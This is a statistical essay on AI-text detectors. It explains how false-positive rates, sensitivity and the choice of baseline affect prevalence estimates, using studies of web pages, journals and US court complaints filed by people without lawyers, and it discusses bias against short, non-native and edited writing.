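| 100% | 4.0% | 0 | 9.6 | 19% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4 | 9.6 | 19% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 41 | 9.2 | 18% |
| 20% | 21.1% | 168 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 10% | 44.4% | 400 | 5.6 | 11% |
| 5% | 100% | 950 | 0 | 0% |

A detector that misses most machine-drafted text can reach 50 flags only if there is a lot of such text. Only human-written texts can produce false flags, and there are fewer of them when models draft more of the texts.

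This is no reason to prefer a weak detector, because lower sensitivity raises φ when the collection is held fixed instead of the number of flags. With π at 10% and α at 1%, cutting β from 90% to 50% raises φ from 9% to 15%, because the detector makes fewer correct flags and just as many false ones. The number of flags is fixed for a monitor who has already counted them, and who therefore knows q but not π.

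For that monitor, not knowing β does little damage to an estimate of φ. Between sensitivities of 50% and 100%, φ moves by one percentage point. The estimate of prevalence doubles over the same range, and in the last row it reaches 100%. (Sensitivity can't be below 5% here, because q is a weighted average of α and β and has to lie between them.)

*Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) proves a similar result for watermarks, which are statistical signals that a provider hides in its model's choice of words. If users can edit the text without limit, the share of documents that came from the model could be as high as 100%, since a thoroughly edited document can look exactly like a human one. The lower limit on that share, (q − α) / (1 − α), requires only α, but a useful upper limit requires assuming that some minimum amount of the signal survives editing. With that assumption,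 the method gave a range of about 14% to 38% in a test where the true share was 20%. A stylometric detector has no built-in signal from which to derive a comparable minimum sensitivity.

### The net flagged share and how to correct it

Subtracting α from both sides of the equation for q gives a simple expression for the net flagged share:

q − α = π(β − α)

This assumes that α is the same now as in the baseline. If so, the net flagged share is lower than the true prevalence, because β − α is less than 1 for any real detector. In the journal example, the net flagged share is 10% × 0.69, or 6.9%. This is also slightly lower than the share of manuscripts that the detector correctly flagged, which is 7%. The subtraction removes ten false flags per 1,000 manuscripts, as in the 2019 baseline, but people wrote only 900 of every 1,000 new manuscripts, and the detector flagged nine of those.

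Dividing by β − α recovers the prevalence:

π = (q − α) / (β − α)

For the journal, 6.9% / 0.69 = 10%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The abstract describes the frequency of positive tests as a "bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied the correction to computer science papers on arXiv to find out whether review papers contained more machine-generated text than other papers. One of their methods estimates the machine-generated share of a whole group of papers from the adjectives in them. For papers from 2020 to 2022, it gave 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for the rest. They used those figures as α for each group and assumed perfect sensitivity. The corrected estimates for 2025 were 28.2% of reviews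 and 18.9% of other papers.

These estimates are more like minimums than best guesses, because assuming perfect sensitivity makes the divisor as large as possible. The researchers also ran a commercial detector, which flagged none of the older papers they tested but 43.3% of reviews and 23.3% of other papers from 2025. We would expect this if the first method had missed some machine-generated text, although the two methods don't measure quite the same thing.

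A sensitivity figure that is too high causes the same kind of error. Visokay and colleagues' main detector was trained on the training portion of one of their benchmarks, and it scored almost perfectly on that benchmark's test portion. Excluding those results lowered its measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Using the higher figure would have lowered their prevalence estimate by roughly 20%.

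The correction is unreliable when β is close to α. If the two are equal, the detector flags the same share of texts whoever wrote them, and q contains no information about π. If they are close, a small change in q changes the estimate a lot. With α at 1% and β at 3%, a flagged share of 1.5% implies a prevalence of 25%, and a share of 2% implies 50%. A share of 5% would imply an impossible 200%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain that an estimate below 0% or above 100% means that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share at any prevalence. One likely cause is that the rates came from a population unlike the one under study.

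### When the false-positive rate is wrong

The ceiling on φ is roughly α / q, so doubling α roughly doubles it. The next table gives the ceiling for different values of α and q.

| Flagged share now (q) | If α is 1% | If α is 2% | If α is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 100% | impossible |
| 5% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 47% |
| 25% | 3% | 6% | 16% |

Consider the second row. A monitor who calibrated the detector at 1% and now sees 5% of texts flagged would report that at most 19% of the flags are false. If human writing now crosses the threshold 2% of the time, the ceiling is 39%. If it crosses 5% of the time, human writing alone would produce every flag, and there may be no machine-drafted text in the collection at all. The monitor's own data look identical in all three cases. (The entry "impossible" is for a flagged share lower than the rate for human text alone, which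 can't happen if the detector flags machine-drafted text more often than human text.)

The guarantee that the net flagged share understates prevalence also depends on α staying the same, because the subtraction counts any extra false flags as AI use. Whether human style has changed enough to matter is an empirical question.

When the flagged share is high, drift in human writing is unlikely to explain all of it. If q is 25%, α would have to have risen from 1% to 25% for human writing to account for every flag, which would be a remarkable change within a few years. But α can be wrong by that much without any drift if researchers estimate it from the wrong kind of text.

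Visokay and colleagues found this problem with web pages that mix English and another language. The threshold that flagged 1% of benchmark text flagged 28.5% of such pages from before 2022. Anyone who assumed the 1% rate also held for these pages would have calculated that at most 2.5% of the flags were false, when practically all of them were.

The researchers avoided this mistake by using error rates from the old pages. For August 2026, they estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages and 20.2% of bilingual pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Combining those estimates with a sensitivity of 72.5% and the false-positive rates from before 2022 (4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones) gives a φ of about 11% for English-only pages and 61% for bilingual pages. The calculation is rough because sensitivity may differ between the two groups and is probably different for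 edited text. Still, the same detector at the same threshold could produce mostly correct flags on English-only pages and mostly false flags on bilingual ones.

### How large the baseline has to be

Even a well-chosen baseline gives only an estimate of α, because it contains a limited number of texts. If a detector flags 1% of r independent baseline texts, the standard error of that figure is √(α(1 − α) / r). The table shows the approximate 95% interval for the true rate when the observed rate is 1%, and how that range affects the ceiling on φ when q is 5%.

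| Baseline texts | Flags | Plausible range for α | Ceiling on φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 10% to 35% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 15% to 23% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 18% to 20% |

Researchers who set the cutoff so that exactly 1% of the baseline exceeds it face the same uncertainty, because another sample from the same source would give a different rate.

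Brooks and colleagues report 39 flags on 2,965 old articles, which is consistent with an underlying false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1.8%. The order of the figures in the paper suggests that the same detector flagged 156 new articles. If it did, the maximum share of those flags that could be false is between 16% and 32%, depending on the underlying rate. A rate of exactly 1% would put that maximum at 18%.

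These ranges assume that the baseline texts are independent of each other, but web pages often aren't. Visokay and colleagues found that false flags cluster within websites, which suggests that page templates trigger the detector. Ten thousand pages from a few hundred sites therefore give a less precise estimate of α than ten thousand pages that each come from a different site, and the true uncertainty is larger than in the table.

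Sampling error in α also carries over into the corrected estimate of prevalence. Edwards and colleagues give the variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which in the notation used here is

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + β(1 − β)π²/m + α(1 − α)(1 − π)²/r] / (β − α)²

Here n is the number of texts under study, m is the number of known machine-drafted texts used to measure β, and r is the size of the human baseline. Another reason to distrust the correction when β is close to α is that the divisor is then small, which inflates all three sources of error.

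For example, in a survey of HIV among pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of 225 participants (5.3%) tested positive. The test's false-positive rate came from a separate study, in which one of only 32 people without HIV had tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data could not rule out a prevalence close to zero. About four-fifths of the variance in the corrected estimate came from the small sample of 32. Testing thousands more survey participants would not have reduced that part, though it would have removed most of the remaining fifth.

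A monitor with millions of new documents and a small baseline is in a similar position, and a large collection can make an error in α more misleading. Ye simulated a watermark detector whose assumed false-positive rate was wrong by one percentage point. With 2,000 documents, the method's intervals for the share of watermarked text were wide enough to contain the true value. With 100,000 documents, the intervals were much narrower and missed it too often. Measuring the false-positive rate on a separate sample of human documents fixed the problem, but that sample had to be large to keep the intervals narrow.

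## How many flagged court complaints were written without AI?

To put an upper limit on false flags, we need the share of complaints flagged now and the share flagged in the baseline. For complaints by people suing in US federal court without a lawyer, Cohen-Sasson publishes only the difference between these shares. We can still estimate the baseline share because the flag depends on a simple sum of three ranks.

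Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of non-prisoner federal civil cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9% after it. This rise prompted Cohen-Sasson to look for AI drafting in 12,842 of these plaintiffs' complaints, taken from CourtListener, a public archive of court records. The complaints date from fiscal years 2018 to 2025 and come from the two categories where self-representation grew most, civil rights and "other statutory" claims.

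### Three ranks and a cutoff

Each complaint gets a rank between 0 and 1 on three measures: sentence-length variation, marker words and lexical diversity (the moving-average type-token ratio). AI text tends to have sentences of more even length, so the ranking for sentence-length variation is reversed to make a higher rank mean more AI-like text on every measure.

The paper describes the combined score as the average of the three ranks and flags complaints that score above 2.25. An average of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, so the score must be the sum, and 2.25 corresponds to an average rank of 0.75. A complaint with ranks of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45 scores 2.30 and is flagged despite being unremarkable on one measure, while one with ranks of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.65 scores 2.20 and is not flagged.

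The cutoff flags far less than a quarter of the baseline, even though it corresponds to an average rank at the 75th percentile, because three ranks seldom average 0.75 or more. Similarly, three dice average five or more only 9% of the time, although a single die shows a five or a six a third of the time.

The net flagged share, 13.9 percentage points for freely drafted complaints, was only 4.3 points for complaints on court forms.

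### Reconstructing the baseline

The baseline rates below are a reconstruction, not figures Cohen-Sasson reports. They are based on the assumptions that, in pre-AI complaints, each rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the three ranks are independent.

Each complaint is then a point in a cube whose sides have length 1. The flagged complaints are in the corner where all three ranks are high, with a combined shortfall from their maximums of less than 0.75. This corner is a pyramid with a volume of 0.75³/6, or 7.0% of the cube, so the score should flag about 7.0% of human-written complaints. Adding the net share gives 20.9% for complaints filed after ChatGPT's release.

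With α at 7.0% and q at 20.9%, the ceiling derived earlier for the false-positive share (φ) is 29%. The score would flag about 209 of every 1,000 later complaints, and at most 60 of those would have been written without AI. The paper also gives net shares for a looser and a stricter cutoff, which allow the same calculation.

| Cutoff | Baseline flagged (reconstructed) | Net flagged share (reported) | Later flagged share | Ceiling on φ |
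|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 16.7% | 15.4 points | 32.1% | 42% |
| 2.25 | 7.0% | 13.9 points | 20.9% | 29% |
| 2.50 | 2.1% | 10.3 points | 12.4% | 15% |

Flags are least reliable for complaints that barely pass the cutoff. About 8.5% of later complaints score between 2.25 and 2.50, compared with about 5% of the baseline, so up to half of the flags in that band could be false.

One result in the paper supports the assumption that ranks are evenly spread. All three measures were above their 75th percentiles in 2.08% of pre-AI complaints, which Cohen-Sasson gives as 1.33 times the share expected if the measures were independent. The expected share was therefore 1.56%, or 0.25³, so each measure must have passed its threshold in about a quarter of the pre-AI complaints. The ranks may still be uneven among freely drafted complaints alone, since these may score higher or lower than complaints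 on forms.

The multiplier of 1.33 is also evidence against independence, because it means that high ranks tended to occur together even before ChatGPT. This makes high sums more common and raises the baseline, though the effect seems modest. In a standard model of dependence (a Gaussian copula) with the same correlation between every pair of measures, a correlation of about 0.06 reproduces the multiplier. The baseline then rises to about 8.5% and the ceiling to about 32%. If the three ranks were always identical, the baseline would be 25% and the ceiling 52%, but the multiplier would be 16, far above the observed 1.33.

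The ceiling could also be lower. In the paper's outcome analysis, 406 of the 2,317 freely drafted complaints whose cases had ended (17.5%) were flagged. If that were the rate for all later complaints, the baseline would be only 3.6% and the ceiling 18%. But the overall rate was probably higher, because finished cases are more likely to be older ones, from when fewer people used AI.

A stricter rule, which flags only complaints above the 75th percentile on all three measures, needs no reconstruction. The share of complaints it flags rose from 2.08% to 8.31%, so at most 23% of the later flags were false. All of these upper limits assume that human writing has not changed.

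### Four checks on the flags

Cohen-Sasson ran four checks on whether the flags reflect AI use, and the score passed all four. But it would also have passed some of them if people had begun to write differently without using AI.

The quarterly flagged share rose with ChatGPT's weekly users (rank correlation 0.936) and with Google searches for "AI" (0.944). A rank correlation compares only the order of the quarters, so anything that rose in nearly every quarter from 2023 to 2025 would have a correlation close to 1, including a flagged share that rose because human style was slowly changing. The flagged share from 2018 to 2022 would be more informative, because it should have stayed flat if human style was stable.

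The paper also reports the three measures separately. In freely drafted complaints, sentence-length variation fell by 5.8%, marker words became 5.8% more common, and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%, so it is unlikely that one odd measure produced the whole result. But an average can move because a few complaints changed a lot or because all of them changed a little, and only the first looks like AI drafting by a minority.

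The best of the four checks is how often the high ranks occur together. The multiplier rose from 1.33 before ChatGPT to 2.60 after it, an increase of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.52). The later figures imply that each measure alone passed its threshold in about 32% of complaints, up from 25%. If everyone's writing had shifted slightly and the measures were no more closely related than before, about 4% of complaints would have passed all three thresholds, but 8.31% did.

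The numbers fit better if the later complaints include a distinct group. Suppose 15% of them came from a group that passed each threshold 71% of the time, and the rest resembled the baseline. About 32% of the later complaints would again pass each threshold, but about 7% would pass all three.

This check is only partly independent of the flag, although Cohen-Sasson describes it as independent. The check uses the same three measures, and any complaint that passes all three thresholds automatically scores above 2.25.

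The paper's remaining check shows that the net share stays positive at all three cutoffs. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the choice of 2.25, but a general rise in scores would also produce a positive net share at every cutoff. The reconstructed baseline allows a sharper test. If every score had risen by the same amount, we would get the same estimate of that rise at each cutoff. Instead, the rise needed to explain the later flagged shares is about 0.25 at the cutoff of 2.00, 0.33 at 2.25 and 0.41 at 2.50. The increase is concentrated among the highest scores, as we would expect if some complaints had changed a great deal and most had not.

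So there is fairly good evidence that a new group of complaints appeared, and AI drafting is the obvious explanation, but a change in who files could account for part of the group. Self-represented plaintiffs filed 54.7% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, and the share with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. If the new plaintiffs were better educated, for example, they might use a wider vocabulary without AI, and the false-positive rate would have risen even though no individual's writing had changed.

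### Court forms as an allowance for drift

Complaints on court forms offer a rough way to allow for such changes. Cohen-Sasson uses them as a "quasi-control group" because a template leaves less room for AI drafting.

Suppose that nobody used AI on the forms, so that the entire 4.3-point increase came from changes in human writing or in who was filing. If freely drafted complaints had the same increase, their false-positive rate would now be 11.3% instead of 7.0%. At most 48% of flagged complaints would then be false flags, up from 29%, and the increase in flagged complaints that could be attributed to AI would fall from 13.9 points to 9.6.

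AI use probably inflates this allowance, since some people surely used AI to fill in forms. But the allowance may also miss some changes in human style, because template wording would hide them just as it hides AI drafting. We can't tell which error is bigger. The false-positive rate would have to have tripled to 20.9% for changes in human writing to explain every extra flag, and we see no sign of a change that large in the forms.

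### What false flags do to the dismissal rates

The paper reports that, among freely drafted complaints in finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* described some of the paper's comparisons as between suits filed "using AI" and suits filed without it, but some flagged complaints involved no AI drafting and some unflagged ones did.

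If these errors are unrelated to the strength of the case, they make the gap in dismissal rates look smaller than it is. Suppose the share of false flags is at its ceiling of 29% and the score missed no AI-drafted complaints. Courts would then have dismissed the human-written complaints in the flagged group at the ordinary rate of 53.6%. For the whole group to reach 61.1%, they must have dismissed about 64% of the AI-drafted ones, which would make the true gap about 10.5 points rather than 7.5.

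AI-drafted complaints that the score misses shrink the observed gap further. If the score flagged only half of the AI-drafted complaints, about 23% of flagged complaints would be human-written and about 20% of unflagged ones would be AI-drafted. The true gap would then be about 13 points.

The opposite can happen if false flags fall mainly on people with weak cases. Suppose AI drafting made no difference, so courts dismissed AI-drafted complaints at the same 53.6% rate as unflagged ones. With 29% false flags, the reported gap would appear if courts dismissed about 80% of the falsely flagged complaints, which seems unlikely. With 48% false flags, the estimate that allows for drift, the required rate drops to about 69%, which is more plausible.

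Legal citations may cause some of these false flags. Flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for unflagged ones. Citations contain many names and numbers that seldom recur, so a person who pads a weak complaint with them might raise its lexical diversity and get it flagged. The forms are evidence against this explanation, since flagged forms had fewer citations than unflagged ones (4.44 and 5.79).

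The paper compares dismissal rates only among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release. If courts also dismissed high-scoring complaints more often before then, some of the gap has nothing to do with AI.

The comparison also isn't adjusted for where or when people filed. The flagged share ranged from 14.9% in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, to 33.3% in the Tenth, so differences between courts could account for part of the gap. Timing is a bigger worry because flags became more common over time, and a recent case can be among the finished ones only if it ended quickly. Cases that end quickly are often dismissals, so the newer complaints, which were flagged more often, would look worse. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges this problem and describes the results as associations rather than effects of AI.

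Shah and Levy dealt with this by looking only at cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended and counting only outcomes within 180 days of filing, so every case had the same amount of time. Judges' dismissals made up about 60% of resolved self-represented cases before AI and 63% after. This result and Cohen-Sasson's can both be right, though they appear to conflict. If 15% of complaints were AI-drafted and their dismissal rate was 10.5 points higher, the overall rate would rise by only 1.6 points.

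The sample is too small to say much about how often AI-drafted complaints win. Only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment for one side, and the reported win rate of 6.4% amounts to three wins. If one of those three complaints was flagged falsely, only two of the wins would belong to AI-drafted complaints.

### Other studies of court filings

Shah and Levy's own search for AI text used a neural detector, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of the three-part score. The detector flagged 1.0% of federal complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. It had flagged only one of 800 older complaints, and if that rate held, at most 1.4% of the later flags would be false. But a rate based on one flag is uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. In that case, up to about 8% of the later flags would be false overall, and up to about 70% of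 those for 2023, when the detector flagged just two of 200 complaints.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Cohen-Sasson's. The sample includes complaints by lawyers, and Shah and Levy believe it underrepresents people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload many of the archive's documents.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for the detector's accuracy contained no legal text. The 800 old complaints largely resolve this objection for false flags on lawyers' writing. They are weaker evidence about self-represented writers, and they can't show how much AI text the detector misses.

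The reply also argues that household debt and the retreat of federal enforcement may have driven more people to sue. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts notes in Law360 Pulse that self-represented filings also rose during the Great Recession, and says nobody has shown that AI caused lawsuits that would not otherwise have happened. This is a good objection to blaming AI for the number of lawsuits, but it explains the flags much less well, because debt would not obviously make complaints read like a language model's, even if it brought different people to court.

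*AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026 by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that a detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers point out that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of repeated boilerplate, which give a detector less information to use.

To choose better settings, they compared filings in which judges had found invented citations, a strong sign of AI use, with filings from before ChatGPT. Their estimate of the share of Santa Clara complaints written with AI assistance rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures leave out debt collection cases. People who file invented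 citations are probably careless users of AI, so the method may miss filings by more careful users.

The increase was steepest among people without lawyers. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. If Cohen-Sasson's score flagged 7% of the human-written complaints in this group and caught half of the AI-assisted ones, that rise would have reduced the share of flags that were false from about 37% to about 5%.

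## Which human writers does one threshold flag too often?

Some people's own writing crosses the threshold far more often than other people's, although the estimate for Santa Clara assumed that the score wrongly flags 7% of human-written complaints, whoever wrote them. Authorship attribution gives some idea of whose writing is affected, because its methods make more mistakes when texts are short, when they differ in genre or topic from the comparison samples, and when those samples come from the wrong population. If people's habits of style are stable, a method that is wrong about someone once is likely to be wrong about them again.

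### Short texts

Eder, in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, measured how long a sample must be to identify its author. From each of 100 English novels by 33 authors, he drew random samples of words, 100 at each length, and tried to match each sample to its author using the other 99 novels. Very short samples were matched poorly, sometimes with none correct. For many novels, accuracy then rose steeply and levelled off before 2,000 words, well below the 5,000 that Eder had suggested in earlier work. For others, such as John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress*, it never levelled off.

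Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, ran a similar test on AI detectors, using passages of 10 to 200 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, and ten tokens are seven or eight English words.) One of their detectors, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. Another uses log-likelihood, which is closely related to perplexity and averages the logarithm of the probability that the model GPT-2 gives each token. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200-token human passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews, then applied it to shorter human passages.

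| Length in tokens | Human passages flagged by Binoculars | Human passages flagged by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 24.0% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 6.8% | 5.8% |

(The last row isn't exactly 5% because these are different passages from the ones used to set the threshold.)

Binoculars flags more short passages because an average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, just as ten coin tosses often give 70% heads and 200 tosses almost never do. At a quarter of the length, the spread of human scores doubles. A threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, where it flags 1% of human text, is now only 1.16 above it, where it flags 12%. In general,

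α(n) = 1 − Φ(z √(n / n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the researchers set the threshold, n is the new length, and z is the threshold's distance above the human average at n₀, in standard deviations. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a point. For Binoculars at ten tokens, the formula predicts 36%, compared with the 29% that Janga and Zhan measured.

The formula assumes that the average human score is the same at every length. This was true of Binoculars but not of log-likelihood, where the human average was −3.46 at 200 tokens and −5.48 at 10 tokens. The average was probably lower for short passages because the opening words of a passage are hard to predict without context. Higher scores count as more machine-like, so short human passages fell well below the threshold and log-likelihood flagged few of them.

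Short machine-generated passages also fell below the threshold. Even after Janga and Zhan reset it to flag 5% of ten-token human passages, log-likelihood caught only 3.7% of the machine-generated ones, which is no better than flagging at random. So the prediction from attribution holds for how well a detector distinguishes the two kinds of text, but the extra mistakes on short texts can be missed machine text rather than false flags.

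Length may not explain all of the figures in the table. News made up a third of the human passages at most lengths but only 2.5% at 200 tokens, because few of the news articles were that long. The formula predicts about 12% for Binoculars at 100 tokens, but the measured rate was 19.1%, so the change in the mix of genres may have contributed.

Other researchers have found opposite effects of text length. Jung, Fuertes Panizo and colleagues (2025) report in *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* that a fixed threshold produces more false flags on shorter human texts. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Reliably Bounding False Positives* that longer texts got more machine-like scores, so a single threshold would falsely flag people who write at length more often. A monitor therefore has to measure the effect of length for the detector in use.

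### Genre and the comparison population

The 2015 PAN contest made authorship verification harder by mixing genres and topics, so the known and disputed documents could come from different domains (*Improving Authorship Verification using Linguistic Divergence*, 2021). The organisers scored entries partly by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to a pair of texts by one author than to a pair by two. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. In the English results listed in *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017), the best system reached 0.811, and eight of the 17 systems scored below 0.7.

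It is hard to say how much of this was due to genre and topic. *Authorship Verification* (2016) describes an entry that scored 0.76 in Dutch but only 0.60 in English and 0.61 in Spanish, and suggests that texts on different topics or in different genres were more common in English and Spanish. That doesn't explain why the entry also scored 0.61 in Greek.

The impostors method provides clearer evidence about the comparison population. Koppel and Winter (2014), in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, test for shared authorship by comparing one document with the other and with texts by other people, the impostors. The program chooses a random subset of features, checks whether the first document is closer to the second than to any impostor, and repeats this many times with new subsets. If the second document is the closest often enough, the program attributes both to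 the same author.

Buz's *Who wrote the web?* summarises results on 500 pairs of 500-word blog excerpts. The method was right 87.4% of the time when the comparison texts, called impostors, came from other blogs in the same genre, and 83.2% of the time when the researchers gathered them through web searches. The web-search impostors therefore produced a third more errors on the same test documents.

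A pre-AI baseline similarly determines which scores a detector treats as unusual for a person. When Janga and Zhan set one log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages from all three of their sources, it flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news passages. Zhu and colleagues set Binoculars to flag 1% of human text in one collection and then tested it on others. Collections with a single kind of writing, such as BBC news or scientific abstracts, led to higher false-positive rates than mixed ones. The bilingual web pages that Visokay and colleagues studied are a more extreme case of the same mismatch.

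### Non-native and edited writing

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that detectors of the time flagged many essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. A common explanation is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, and repeat themselves more, which makes their text more predictable. The direction of the bias should depend on the detector. For example, machine text had the higher lexical diversity in Shan and colleagues' data, so a detector based on that feature might treat a narrow vocabulary as a sign of human writing.

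Comparisons between native and non-native writers are also hard to interpret, because the two groups may write about different subjects for different purposes. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each document. A commercial editing service gave them 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and admissions documents, along with the versions its native-speaking editors had corrected. They ran 13 detectors on both versions. The table gives the results for 2018 to 2022, when practically every flag should be false.

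| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GLTR | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Log-likelihood | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| RADAR | 75.8% | 70.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| MAGE | 21.9% | 8.9% |
| LastDE+ | 19.5% | 26.4% |
| DiVeye | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BiScope | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | 0.1% | 0.2% |
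| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |

(Another table in the paper gives different rates for some detectors in the same period, such as 88.3% for RADAR on the originals.)

The rates near 100% probably reflect the cutoffs more than any trait of non-native writing. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, instead of calibrating on human text. For log-likelihood, this meant flagging any document with an average above −5. Janga and Zhan's 200-token human passages averaged −3.46, with a standard deviation of 0.42. If the two studies computed the score the same way, a cutoff of −5 would flag nearly all human writing, native or not.

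The rates near zero are also hard to interpret, because the study included no machine-written text, so we don't know how much of it these detectors miss. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers either, so we can't use it to measure how much more often detectors flag non-native writers.

It does provide good evidence about editing, because the author and content stayed the same. Corrections by a human editor cut MAGE's flag rate by 13 percentage points and raised LastDE+'s by seven. Heavier editing had larger effects. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 in the least-edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 in the most-edited fifth. Paying for editing may therefore make a researcher less likely to be flagged by one detector but more likely to be flagged by another.

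Calibrating on the service's old manuscripts would lower even the log-rank detector's false-positive rate to 1%. But that 1% would be an average over edited and unedited work, which could still have quite different rates.

### Two groups behind one rate

Suppose a journal receives 9,000 manuscripts, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. The rate is 5% for one group of authors, who submitted 1,000 of the manuscripts, and 0.5% for everyone else. In both groups, AI models drafted 10% of the manuscripts, and the detector flags 70% of those.

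| | Low-rate authors | High-rate authors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Human-written | 7,200 | 900 | 8,100 |
| Correct flags | 560 | 70 | 630 |
| False flags | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| False-positive share (φ) | 6% | 39% | 11% |

About one flag in nine is false overall. An editor who applied that figure to every author would overestimate the share of false flags for most authors and greatly underestimate it for the high-rate ones, who submit a ninth of the manuscripts but receive more than half of the false flags.

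The pooled false-positive rate also makes AI use look more common in the high-rate group when it is equally common in both. The true prevalence is 10% in each group, but the detector flags 11.5% of manuscripts in the high-rate group and 7.5% in the other. If the editor corrects both figures with the pooled rate of 1%, the estimated prevalence is 15% in the high-rate group and 9% in the other.

A change in who submits manuscripts would change the overall false-positive rate, as it might for the court complaints. If the high-rate authors wrote a third of the human-written manuscripts instead of a ninth, that rate would double to 2%.

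### The same writer twice

A teacher who doubts a flag might run the detector on another essay by the same student, but false flags on one student's essays are probably not independent. According to Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, one of the main assumptions of authorship attribution is that features of a person's style recur with enough stability for comparison. If those features triggered the detector once, they will probably do so again. An honest student's chance of two false flags is therefore probably higher than the 0.01% it would be if each essay had an independent 1% chance of being flagged.

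Suppose 2% of honest students write in a style that the detector flags 30% of the time, and it flags the others 0.4% of the time. The average is still about 1%. The chance that two essays by a randomly chosen honest student both get flagged is about 0.18%, which is 18 times what it would be if the flags were independent. An honest student who has been flagged once has about an 18% chance of being flagged again.

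In one extreme case among the novels Eder tested, his methods did not attribute Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* to Stevenson, however many words he sampled from it. The wrong answers were inconsistent, and Eder suggests treating such inconsistency as a warning. An AI detector gives no similar warning, because its wrong answer about human text is always the same, "machine".

Za'rour and Altakhaineh (2026), in *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing*, studied an academic who writes in a second language and whose papers had repeatedly been flagged by detectors. They built two simple imitations of a detector from features such as formulaic phrasing and low lexical diversity. One flagged 62% of the papers and the other 38%. The researchers chose this academic because of the earlier flags, so the case doesn't show how common such writers are. The imitations also may not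 behave like commercial detectors.

A monitor could check whether the threshold repeatedly flags the same writers by collecting several pre-AI texts from each writer and counting how many writers get more than one flag. A baseline with one text per writer can give the right average false-flag rate without showing that a few writers receive most of the flags.

### Separate thresholds

One way to make error rates more even is to calibrate separately for each length, genre or group. A method called conformal calibration does this and comes with a guarantee about the false-positive rate. It is much like the ordinary baseline method, with a small correction for the size of the baseline. For a 300-word student essay and a target of 1%, the steps are:

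1. Collect human essays of about that length from before language models were common. Suppose there are 999.
2. Run the detector on the old essays and the new one.
3. Count the old essays that score at least as high as the new one, add one, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.
4. Flag the new essay if its p-value is 1% or less.

The detector flags a new essay if six old essays score at least as high (a p-value of 0.7%), but not if 14 do (1.5%).

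The guarantee comes from the ranking. If a person wrote the new essay and it comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1st to 1,000th, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten, whatever the distribution of scores. Janga and Zhan also tried fitting a normal distribution to Binoculars scores and setting the threshold from the curve. That threshold was meant to flag 5% of human passages but flagged only 1.1% to 3.2%.

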